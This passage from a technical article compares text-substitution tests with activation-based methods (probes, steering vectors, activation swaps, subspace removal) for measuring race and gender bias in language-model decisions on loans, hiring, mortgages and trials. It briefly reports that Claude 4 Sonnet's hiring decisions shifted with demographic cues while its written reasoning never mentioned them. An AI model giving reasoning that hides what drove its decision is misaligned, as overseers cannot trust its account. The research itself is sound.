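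Mediation analysis replaces an activation with its value from another text. Jesse Vig and co-authors used it in 2020 to trace how gender bias passes through particular attention heads and neurons. Let x be the loan file with a male cue, x′ the same file with a female cue, and m the part of the activations under study. Write f(x; m′) for the score on x when m takes its value from x′, and f(x′; m) for the reverse. Then

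$$\text{total} = f(x') - f(x), \qquad \text{indirect} = f(x; m') - f(x), \qquad \text{direct} = f(x'; m) - f(x)$$

Suppose the score for "bad" is 0.40 for the man and 0.34 for the woman, a total effect of −0.06. Inserting the woman's last-token activation at layer 20 into the man's run lowers his score to 0.36. This is an indirect effect of −0.04, so most of the cue's effect passes through that activation. The indirect and direct effects add up to the total only if the two routes don't interact.

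Swapping can also reveal effects that an input substitution test misses. If the cue raises the score by 0.03 through one attention head and lowers it by 0.03 through another, the total effect is zero, but a swap at either head alone would change the score.

### Why steering vectors for one attribute differ

The simplest steering vector is the difference of means,

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for the two groups. A probe's weights are another candidate, but they can point elsewhere because the probe's purpose is to separate the groups. If both groups' activations are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

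A vector that is better for reading an attribute can be worse for changing it. In a simple example, activations have two entries. The gender groups differ by 1 on average in the first entry and not at all in the second. Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0). The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of the second entry cancels some of the noise in the first. The angle between the two vectors is 39°. Steering with the probe's weights would raise the first entry and lower the second, although the two normally rise and fall together and the second has nothing to do with gender.

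*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) measured both abilities for the distinction between singular and plural subjects. At layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference of means classified 93.3% of new sentences correctly and the probe weights 93.2%. The paper then tested whether each vector could make the model switch verbs, for example from "is" to "are". The original verb was still about 19 times as likely as the alternative after the intervention with the probe weights, but only 1.7 times as likely after the one with the difference of means.

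Both vectors had mostly picked up whether the subject came with a relative clause, rather than whether it was singular or plural. In the training sentences, 95% of the plural subjects had a relative clause ("The grandfathers that the father visits") and 95% of the singular ones did not. When Karlekar and colleagues reversed this association in the test sentences, accuracy fell to 6% for the difference of means and 19% for the probe weights. A gender vector made from files in which nearly all the women are nurses could fail in the same way. One remedy is to extract a separate vector for each job and keep only the part these vectors share. Karlekar and colleagues propose a similar method, and their shared direction was 84.5% accurate on the reversed sentences.

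Cyberey and colleagues use a weighted difference of means. They weight each text by how strongly the model associates it with one group, measured as a difference in probabilities. If the model gives "female" a probability of 0.90 and "male" 0.10 after a sentence, the sentence gets a weight of 0.80. A sentence with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gets a weight of 0.10. The resulting vector reflects the model's gender associations, including stereotypes, which may differ from the dataset's labels.

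A race vector depends on the texts used to extract it as well as on the formula. Cyberey and colleagues extracted one vector from sentences in two dialects and another from texts that people wrote to express a racial identity. The cosine between the two vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 in Ministral-8B. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so the vectors clearly have something in common. But a cosine of 0.68 is an angle of 47°, and results for "the race direction" could differ considerably depending on which vector is used.

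### A sensitivity score for an internal direction

Been Kim and co-authors proposed in 2018 to measure how fast the output changes as an activation moves along a vector. Let f be the part of the network from the chosen layer onwards, so that f(h) is the output score. For a small step λ, the first-order approximation is

$$f(h + \lambda v) \approx f(h) + \lambda \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_k} v_k$$

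Subtracting f(h), dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero gives the directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\lambda \to 0} \frac{f(h + \lambda v) - f(h)}{\lambda} = \nabla f(h) \cdot v$$

A score of −0.05 means the output falls by about 0.05 per unit of λ, at least for small steps. Cyberey and colleagues estimate the average change per unit over larger steps. They steer every file with 11 values of λ from −1 to 1, fit a straight line to the outputs, and use its slope as the model's sensitivity. A straight line would miss a U-shaped response, in which steering either way raises the output.

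The slope of a partial dependence curve is also an average derivative, but with respect to an input. For an input a, such as age, it is the average of ∂f/∂a over all cases. The chain rule connects the two quantities:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \nabla f(h) \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}$$

Changing the input moves the activations in the direction ∂h/∂a, which the model's earlier layers determine. Steering instead moves them along a fixed vector v that the researcher chooses.

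The two can disagree even when both are accurate. Suppose that changing the gender cue in a file moves the activations by Δh. Split this into a part along v and a remainder, Δh = cv + r. For small changes,

$$f(x') - f(x) \approx c\,S(x) + \nabla f(h) \cdot r$$

If S is −0.05 and the cue moves the activations by only c = 0.2, the gender direction contributes −0.05 × 0.2 = −0.01 to the score. If the remainder, r, contributes +0.01, perhaps because the cue also affects how formal the file seems, the two cancel and an input substitution test shows no effect. A cue can also change the score through r when S is zero.

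The slopes also have different units. The slope for age is in points per year, while the slope for a steering vector depends on the vector's length. Cyberey and colleagues scale their vector so that λ from −1 to 1 covers the range of gender signals in a validation set. Moving λ across that whole range changes the score by twice the sensitivity, but a typical change of cue might cover only a fraction of it.

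### A chatbot's model of its user

The user probes that Garg compared with a text classifier come from an early and influential steering experiment on personal attributes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, displayed the probes' estimates next to a Llama-2-Chat-13B chatbot and let 19 people try it. Users could watch the estimates change during a conversation and fix an attribute at a chosen value, which steered the chatbot's activations toward that value.

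Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes. "Reading" probes used the activation at the end of an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and "control" probes used the activation at the last token of the user's message. To compare the two sets, they wrote 30 questions per attribute, steered layers 20 to 29 towards opposite kinds of user, and asked GPT-4 to match each pair of answers to the two users. Random guessing would be right half the time.

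| | Age | Gender | Education | Socio-economic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For every attribute, the control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes but steered the model better, succeeding on 117 of the 120 questions overall compared with 105. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes learned from activations the model was using to answer varied requests, while the reading probes learned only from activations for naming the attribute.

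Some effects were troubling. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards low socio-economic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. But the researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and they set the strength of the steering themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often these directions affect ordinary conversations.

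### Race subspaces that transfer poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for a set of directions through which an applicant's name affects a model's decisions. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct short profiles of university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names, although their qualifications were the same.

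The search used pairs of profiles, a target t and a source s. Let P project an activation onto a candidate subspace, and let P⊥ project it onto everything else. The intervention combines the two profiles:

$$h' = P_\perp h(t) + P\,h(s)$$

Training adjusts the subspace until the model's answer for h′ matches the answer it would give if the target profile had the source's name. For Gemma, the match rate reached 85% at layer 10 for admissions and 84% at layer 12 for hiring. For Llama, the best rate was 72%. With balanced answers, guessing would give about 50%.

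This is stronger evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, because the training target is the model's own decision. However, the subspace has 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it can hold much besides race. Anything about a name that affects the decision, including the class or age it suggests, improves the match.

Nguyen and Tan then tried to reduce the bias by replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races. To measure bias, they took the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions on each profile, one for each race, then averaged it over profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 50 if two races get a "yes" and two a "no", and 43 if one race's decision differs from the other three. Gemma's score of 13.5 for admissions therefore means that the name changed the decision for roughly 27% to 31% of profiles.

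They also tested whether the subspace from admissions worked elsewhere.

| Gemma's task | Bias score, no intervention | Race subspace averaged | Change in acceptance rate (points) | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 | 0.0 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 | 4.0 |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 | 6.5 |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 | 23.0 |

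A low bias score can be meaningless without the acceptance rate. Removing a random subspace reduced the bias score for admissions to zero because the model then rejected everyone. When the profile was a bulleted list, averaging the race subspace cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%, which left few acceptances to distribute unequally.

In hiring, removing a random subspace achieved more than half the reduction that removing the race subspace did, which makes the apparently better transfer to that task less convincing. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked about as well as averaging the race subspace (5.1 compared with 4.8), so there is little sign the subspace had captured stated race. Transfer was even weaker for Llama.

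The random control is also imperfect because Nguyen and Tan removed the random directions but averaged the race directions, and removal is more disruptive. Averaging a random subspace of the same size would have been a closer comparison.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks had more success with transfer. They tested models on 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changing the names to signal race and gender, and included instructions against bias in every prompt. In simple prompts, four open-weight models showed gaps of at most about 2 percentage points. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture increased the gaps. For Mistral Small 24B, the interview rate was then 11 points higher for Black candidates than for White ones. The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

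The researchers used the short synthetic scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues to compute race and gender directions. Each direction was a difference of means, with each entry divided by its standard deviation. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along both directions, at every token and every layer. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the scenarios were quite unlike résumés.

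If two versions of a résumé differed only along the removed directions, the removal would make their activations identical and eliminate the gap. The small remaining gaps therefore suggest that these directions accounted for most of the names' effect on the decision. The gap could also be small if the removal left the model unable to use most of the résumé, but other checks make this unlikely. In prompts that already showed little bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

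In another test, the résumés had no identifying names but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the same intervention greatly reduced the difference. This is evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige or location, but it is not conclusive, because a race direction made from names may also contain information about class or prestige.

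Closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same company details, but the researchers couldn't edit their activations. Reading the model's written reasoning could not replace editing activations, because for 63 résumés Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal while its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

#### Perceived expertise as an intermediate step

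In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used a modified version of this hiring task to study one way demographics might affect a model's decisions. They made an "expertise" vector from sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and their opposites, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations.

| Model | Hired, expertise subtracted | Hired, no steering | Hired, expertise added |
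|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Perceived expertise clearly can affect hiring, as it should. For it to transmit bias, race or gender would also have to change the model's reading of expertise. Fuentes and Mueller argue that this happens, but in the caption to their main comparison, which used career questions instead of résumés, they report no significant differences by race or gender. The amount of bias transmitted this way depends on the size of both effects. If a name moved the expertise reading by 0.02 units, and a full unit changed the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, the name would change the hiring rate by half a point through perceived expertise.

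### Are the activations still natural?

Steering can produce activations that no text would. In their mortgage experiments, Tripathy and Buckmann found that the average difference in activations between Black-associated and White-associated names was only about 1% as large as a typical activation. Steering with 40 times that difference therefore adds a vector about 40% as large as a typical activation.

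The effect of steering at a multiple of 1 is the relevant one for claims about the model's present decisions. Its response to a larger push may still reveal a connection between the direction and the decision, which prompts or further training might exploit. Tripathy and Buckmann make a reasonable case that the model could be made to discriminate by showing that training fewer than 6,000 of Gemma-3-12B-IT's 12 billion parameters was enough to do it. Researchers should report the whole curve from small multiples to large ones.

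It also helps to check that the model is still answering the question. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Llama-3.1-8B at the layers where steering had the most effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5. An output score that compares only "approve" with "deny" would not show this. Hu, Li and Gao saw a similar breakdown in *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) when they reversed and amplified the activity of race-linked neurons. Qwen2.5-7B gave unusable answers in 63% of cases at an amplification factor of 20, and in none at a factor of 5.

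Swapping avoids extreme values because each inserted part comes from a real text. But the combination may still be unusual, for example if the inserted part comes from a file with a long credit history and the rest from a file with none. Using texts that differ only in the cue reduces this problem.

### Does the vector carry something else?

A race vector extracted from names may also encode class, age or nationality, because names can signal those too. Steering with it then shows the combined effect of race and these other attributes. If vectors extracted from several kinds of cue give similar results, a confounder is a less likely explanation, though some cues could share one. Names and dialect, for example, could both signal class.

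Removing features chosen only because they correlate with the attribute can make bias worse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which internal features to switch off. For race, removing features that correlated with the attribute increased bias, while removing features chosen for their contribution to the biased output reduced it. For education, however, removing the features that contributed to the output increased the measure of bias by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969. A feature's contribution to an output therefore does not reliably predict the effect of removing it, perhaps because the remaining features interact.

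Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering along gender disturbed the model's use of other information in the loan files. They calculated the first-order Sobol' index of each variable i,

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

which is the share of the variation in the score y that the variable explains by itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any gender cue and 0.34 with steering. Across four models, steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by at most 0.01, while adding names to the files changed them by up to 0.07. This is good evidence that steering left the use of those variables intact. It can't rule out that the vector also carried a concept that isn't a variable in the file, such as politeness or wealth, and raised or lowered every score by a similar amount.

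### Can other parts of the model compensate?

Suppose a researcher removes gender from the last token's activation at layer 20 and the gap between women and men stays the same. The model may not use gender, or attention in layer 21 may copy the information again from the token where the name appears. A null result from a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use gender. Intervening at every layer and token, as Karvonen and Marks did, prevents this copying, but it also changes far more of the computation, so it is more important to check for damage to the model.

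Hu and colleagues found signs of compensation when three models inferred patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or country. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers reversed the activity of two groups of neurons, one linked to explicit racial terms and the other to countries and languages. Reversing the neurons for explicit terms eliminated the most common error in all three models. Reversing those for countries and languages left some of these errors, even though that group had been the more active one in Llama on these notes. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network compensated by supplying the same indirect information.

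The correction rates call for some caution. At a factor of 5, the intervention corrected 100% of the relevant errors for Qwen2.5-7B, about 80% for Llama and 75% for Mistral-7B, but Qwen had made only 27 such errors and Mistral 16. With three possible labels, an intervention that merely suppresses the word "Asian" will also correct many errors. Testing the actual intervention on Asian patients whom the model had labelled correctly would show how often it makes correct answers wrong.

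### Random vectors and placebo groups

Steering is usually compared with adding a random vector of the same length, but this is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. If the score responds mainly to one direction, a random vector will have about a sixtieth of the effect of a vector that points along it. Almost any vector made from real texts, even one unrelated to race, could have a larger effect than the random vector.

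A placebo vector is a stricter test. Tripathy and Buckmann split the White-associated names into two groups and computed the difference between the groups' mean activations, then repeated this for the Black-associated names. These placebo vectors reversed far fewer approvals than the race vector did, but they were also much shorter, so adding the same multiple of them changed the activations less. A test of whether the race vector's direction matters, as well as its length, needs placebo vectors of the same length.

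Researchers can make many placebo vectors by splitting the names differently each time. By chance alone, the race vector would have a larger effect than every one of 19 placebo vectors of equal length about one time in 20. Researchers can also check that steering works by using vectors for attributes that legitimately affect the decision, such as income. If steering along income barely changes a loan score, a small effect of steering along gender may only mean that the chosen layer or strength was ineffective.

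## Do the two approaches agree on the same decisions?

Methods that vary the text and methods that examine activations can disagree about the same model even if both are applied correctly. They can also agree and both be misleading, as a model with only two activations shows.

### A model with two activations

Suppose a loan model's activations are (g, q), where g encodes which of two groups the applicant belongs to, as stated in the file, and q encodes the applicant's qualifications. The value of g is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and q averages 0.5 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. The score is 2q, and higher scores are better for the applicant.

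| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for group | Reads g | 100% accurate |
| Partial dependence on group | Changes g from −1 to 1 and keeps q | 0 |
| Surrogate fitted to group only | 2 × 0.5 − 2 × (−0.5) | Group gap of 2 |
| Steering along the probe's weights, (1, 0) | Leaves q unchanged | 0 |
| Steering by the difference of means, (2, 1) | Raises q by 1 | Score rises by 2 |
| Removing group with LEACE | Replaces (g, q) with (0, q − 0.5g) | Group gap falls from 2 to 0 |

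The model never uses group membership (g), so the partial dependence of zero is correct. The groups' average scores differ by 2 only because their qualifications (q) differ. A surrogate that omits q attributes this difference to g, and so does steering by the difference of means. An auditor might take the match between these two estimates as confirmation that the model uses g, but both come from the same correlation between g and q.

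Adding q to the surrogate fixes the first error, because the coefficient for group is then zero. Matched files fix the second error, because q is the same in both versions if each pair differs only in the stated group. The difference of means is then (2, 0), and steering with it has no effect.

Matched files can also be used to detect when a model does respond to group. Suppose another model infers qualifications partly from the stated group, so that changing g from −1 to 1 raises q by 0.3. The difference of means is now (2, 0.3), and steering with it raises the score by 0.6. An input substitution test also gives 0.6, and this time the agreement is informative.

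### Credit risk and gender

Cyberey and colleagues applied input substitution and steering to four tasks: judging loan applicants, admitting students, answering medical exam questions and deciding criminal trials. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, all from 2024, and added models specialised in finance, medicine and law for the relevant tasks. For the steering tests, they removed explicit mentions of the sensitive attribute or set it to a neutral value.

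For admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found differences of less than one percentage point. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering does not find bias everywhere. On credit questions, the two methods often gave different figures. The table shows the effect on the score for "bad", in percentage points, with negative numbers favouring women. The steering figures are slopes per unit of steering.

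| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering, vector 1 | Steering, vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

For Qwen, another table in the same paper swaps the figures for stated gender and vector 2.

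Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering reveals a real risk that stating the applicant's gender misses. Their best evidence is a test in which they inserted first names into the same 1,000 profiles and grouped the names by the share of US babies with that name who were girls. For Llama, the result with the most strongly gendered names was −4.26, much closer to the steering result than the result with stated gender was. Fin-Llama3 favoured women when tested with names or steered with either vector, but favoured men when gender was stated.

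However, the effect of names shrinks quickly when the set becomes less strict. For Llama, it shrinks from −4.26 to −1.26 once the set includes names for which up to 10% of babies were of the other sex. A name that is 95% female is hardly ambiguous, so something else about the strictest set may matter. If it contains only names registered for a single sex, it leaves out common names such as Mary, which a few boys have been given, and the remaining names may be rarer or newer. For Qwen, the strictest set had a slightly smaller effect than the next strictest.

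The source of the steering vectors raises the same problem as the (2, 1) vector. Vector 1 comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to express gender stereotypes and traits. If the sentences about women also describe more careful people, the vector may partly represent carefulness, and steering with it could lower the estimated credit risk even if the model ignored gender. The Sobol' indices would not show this, because carefulness is not a variable in the files.

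The agreement between the two vectors is also weaker evidence than it appears. Llama's two gender vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so testing the second nearly repeats the first test. Ministral's have a cosine similarity of 0.89, but one gives a slope about 2.5 times as large as the other, the same ratio as between Ministral's results for names and for stated gender.

### Is a steering slope comparable with a group difference?

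Cyberey and colleagues plot the steering slopes and the group differences side by side, so the size of a unit of steering matters. The appendix to their paper defines it. For each validation text, s is the probability that the model associates it with "female" minus the probability for "male", so s runs from −1 to 1. The text's position along the vector is ρ. The length of the steering vector is then

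$$k = \left|\frac{\rho^{+} - \rho^{-}}{s^{+} - s^{-}}\right|$$

Here ρ⁺ and s⁺ are the 90th percentiles of ρ and s among texts the model associates with women, and ρ⁻ and s⁻ are the 10th percentiles among texts it associates with men. One unit of steering therefore moves the activations about as far as a change of 1 in s. Going from a text the model associates entirely with men to one it associates entirely with women takes two units.

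For Llama, a slope of −5.11 implies a change of −10.2 points over two units but only −1.0 over 0.2 units. Suppose k is 20 and changing the gender entry in a loan profile moves the activations by 4 along the vector, which is 0.2 units. The slope then predicts an effect of −1.0, not far from the observed −0.69. In that case, steering and input substitution would agree, and the apparent discrepancy would come from the units.

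The close match between −5.11 and −4.26 is equally hard to interpret, because the two numbers are comparable only if switching from a male to a female name moves the activations about one unit along the vector. Cyberey and colleagues measured where names fall along it, but they used the prompt "The gender of [name] is". A name may move the activations much further in a sentence about gender than in a list of twenty financial details. Steering also changes the activations at every token of the file, whereas a name affects other tokens only through attention.

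### Convictions and race

In the trial task, the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, written in either African American English or mainstream American English. The models had to choose between "convict" and "acquit". In a second version, the prompt stated the defendant's race. The table shows the effect on the conviction rate in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants.

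| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Stating that the defendant was Black reduced convictions in all four models, while steering towards "Black" increased them. The choice of unit can't explain this difference because it doesn't change the sign of either effect.

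Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because two vectors built from different texts give the same direction for each model, while the two text-based tests can give different directions. They suggest that the text-based tests conflict because models often associate a dialect sentence with a group other than the one it is labeled with. This mismatch may explain why dialect has weak effects. The three negative dialect differences may also be noise, since with 500 pairs of statements and five answers per prompt, sampling alone could produce a standard error of up to 1.4 points.

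Neither explanation accounts for the effect of stated race, because the cue is unambiguous and the effect for Llama is about ten times that standard error. A cue's effect is approximately its movement along the vector times the slope, plus the effect of everything else it changes. If stating that the defendant is Black instead of White moved Llama's activations by one unit, the vector would contribute +3.2 points and everything else would have to contribute about −17.7. If it moved them by two units, everything else would have to contribute about −20.9. So even if the steering result is right, the vector doesn't capture most of what determines Llama's response to stated race.

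Perhaps the models associate Black speakers with guilt but also learned during safety training to be lenient when a prompt mentions a defendant's race. Steering might then reveal the association without triggering the leniency. The steering result would then be a useful warning about less explicit cues, but the dialect test used such cues, and only Saul-7B convicted speakers of African American English more often. For a court file that states the defendant's race, the text-based result is the better guide to what these models would do.

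The admissions task also doesn't support a general rule that internal tests find more bias. When the prompt included an applicant's race as well as a matching name, Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance score was 3.18 points higher for Black applicants. The two steering vectors gave slopes of 0.88 and 0.14. For Ministral-8B, the text-based effect was 1.98 points in favour of Black applicants, while the slopes were −1.31 and −1.05.

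### Equal mortgage decisions with different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann avoided some of these problems by using matched applications. Each application listed a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, and there were 15 names for each group. Because the applications were matched, the steering vector can't contain differences in income or credit score, but it can still contain anything else the names suggest, such as class.

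Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 2025 model, approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs. It approved only the application with the White-associated name in 12 of these pairs, and only the one with the Black-associated name in the other 10. The 95% interval for the gap in approval rates is about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, which is strong evidence of equal treatment for these names and applications. The average logit difference between "approve" and "deny" was also about the same for both groups of names at each level of credit score.

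The distance between the two groups' average activations grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 by the second-to-last layer, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as the model amplifying information about race. But the distance was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. It therefore grew about as fast as the activations themselves, and the distances for many other attributes could grow the same way.

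The distance then fell to about 8 in the final layer, which Tripathy and Buckmann interpret as a last safeguard against bias. A simpler possible explanation is that the final measurement was taken after Gemma rescales its activations, which it does just before computing the logits.

#### Decisions that change in only one direction

Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 pairs of applications for the steering tests. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names. The last column shows what should happen if steering towards the Black average steadily lowers the logit difference and steering towards the White average steadily raises it.

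| Original decision | Steering towards | Observed result | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | Black average | Nearly all become denials | Denials |
| Black-associated name, approved | White average | Few change | No change |
| White-associated name, denied | Black average | Few change | No change |
| Black-associated name, denied | White average | Few change | Approvals |

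Only the last row differs from what a steady response would produce. Tripathy and Buckmann treat this difference as evidence that the model has learned a lopsided association between race and credit.

Another explanation is that the denied applications were further from the borderline. If approved applications had a logit difference of about +1 and denied ones about −4, a shift of 2 in either direction would reverse every approval and no denials, even though the effect of steering was equally large in both directions. Comparing the average change in the logit difference for each direction would distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't depend on where the decisions started.

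The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names and in later layers. Like Gemma, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had equal outputs and a growing internal distance, but steering did not reliably reverse Llama's decisions.

In Gemma, steering had little effect in the late layers, even though the distance between the groups was greatest there. To check whether the late difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. It reversed all 32 approvals at a multiple of 10, whereas layer 24's own vector needed a multiple of about 40 to reverse nearly all of them. But the vector from layer 46 is much longer, so the same multiple changes the activations much more. The test shows that the late vector can affect decisions, but not that its direction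 is more relevant to them than layer 24's.

#### What large multiples show about ordinary use

Suppose a multiple of 40, the largest tested, lowers the logit difference by 4 and the response is proportional. A multiple of 1, about the size of an ordinary change of name, would then lower it by 0.1 and reduce a borderline applicant's probability of approval from 50% to 47.5%. If the response is not proportional, the effect of an ordinary change of name could be larger, smaller or zero.

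The comparison of matched applications measured the ordinary effect of race directly and showed almost none, so the steering results are no reason to think that Gemma's decisions contained a hidden penalty against these applicants. The steering results show how a much larger change to the activations can affect decisions. The placebo vectors had a weaker effect, which is some evidence that the steering direction is related to race.

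### Comparisons with a known effect

The methods are easier to judge when the true effect of a change is known. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) directly compared a fitted surrogate with methods based on probes, though for restaurant reviews instead of decisions about people. They asked people to edit 2,299 reviews so that one aspect changed, such as the food or the service, which produced 15,089 texts. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict each review's star rating. Each method had to predict how an edit would change BERT's output without using the edited text, and the prediction was compared with the actual change.

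The surrogate was a logistic regression that predicted BERT's output from the ratings of the food, service, ambiance and noise. One internal method was iterative nullspace projection, and another measured how sensitive the output was to movement along a probe's direction, as the steering slopes do.

The best method overall was a simple baseline that found another real review with the desired ratings and used BERT's output for that review. Nullspace projection matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the change but was worse at predicting its size. The surrogate also matched the best result on at least one measure, while the sensitivity method did worse. The comparison slightly favoured the surrogate because it received estimates of each review's ratings and nullspace projection did not. Nullspace projection also can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect, not of changing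 it from bad to good.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that includes race, gender and age. It uses equations to describe how a person's characteristics influence one another, and GPT-4o turns the results into interviews with nurses, medical posts and job applicants' statements. Changing someone's gender in the equations also changes whatever gender influences, such as work experience, and GPT-4o then writes a new text. The benchmark therefore measures total effects, like those in a total dependence plot. It doesn't include a fitted surrogate, but it compares methods that use only texts with methods that use activations.

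In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted whether a nurse would experience violence at work. The characteristics with the largest true effects on its output were gender, department and age. A method based on probe directions ranked gender, race and seniority highest, and a method that asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the texts chose gender, age and race. Both correctly put gender first but wrongly included race in the top three. In the benchmark's equations, race influences a nurse's department and seniority, so this may be a real case of the shared error in the two-activation model.

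Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the medical posts, because erasing a symptom clearly means that the patient doesn't have it, while erasing gender has no clear meaning. They measured how often each method correctly ordered the effects of two changes. Editing activations with LEACE scored 0.46 and rewriting texts with Gemini scored 0.36, while a method that found similar real texts using a model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.75. The comparison is not exact because LEACE's average covers fewer models. Still, neither editing activations nor editing texts was reliable here.

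#### Agreement without a known effect

Other studies have found that the two approaches agree, but without knowing the true effect. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations and examined how the models encoded candidates' characteristics. Alignment, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, moved the internal encoding of disability towards lower odds of being hired and the encodings of gender and race towards higher odds. This fits the decisions, in which aligned models favoured women and still penalised disabled candidates. The study covers many more models than the credit and mortgage studies, and it measures a change during training, which is better evidence than a measurement at a single point.

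*It's How You Ask* (2026) offers weaker evidence of agreement. It studied prompts phrased in ways associated with women or men. Probes detected the phrasing best at layer 5, and swapping activations between 1,034 pairs of prompts changed the output most in the early layers. The paper concludes that the model uses the information the probes detected. But the swaps replaced whole activations, not just the part that the probes read, and the effect was only 17% smaller at layer 22 than at its peak. The swaps also produced a divergence of 6.5, which, if measured with natural logarithms, means that they typically changed the output probabilities by a factor of about 665. A change of phrasing is unlikely to have such a large effect, so the swaps may have disrupted the model.

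### Varying the text to explain a probe

The two approaches can also work together, with partial dependence explaining the probe instead of the decision. An analyst edits the texts in the usual way but averages a linear probe's reading, w · h + b, instead of the output score:

$$\widehat{\text{PD}}_{\text{probe}}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[w \cdot h\left(t(x^{(i)}, v)\right) + b\right]$$

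The result shows which words or habits of writing make the probe's reading more female or more male.

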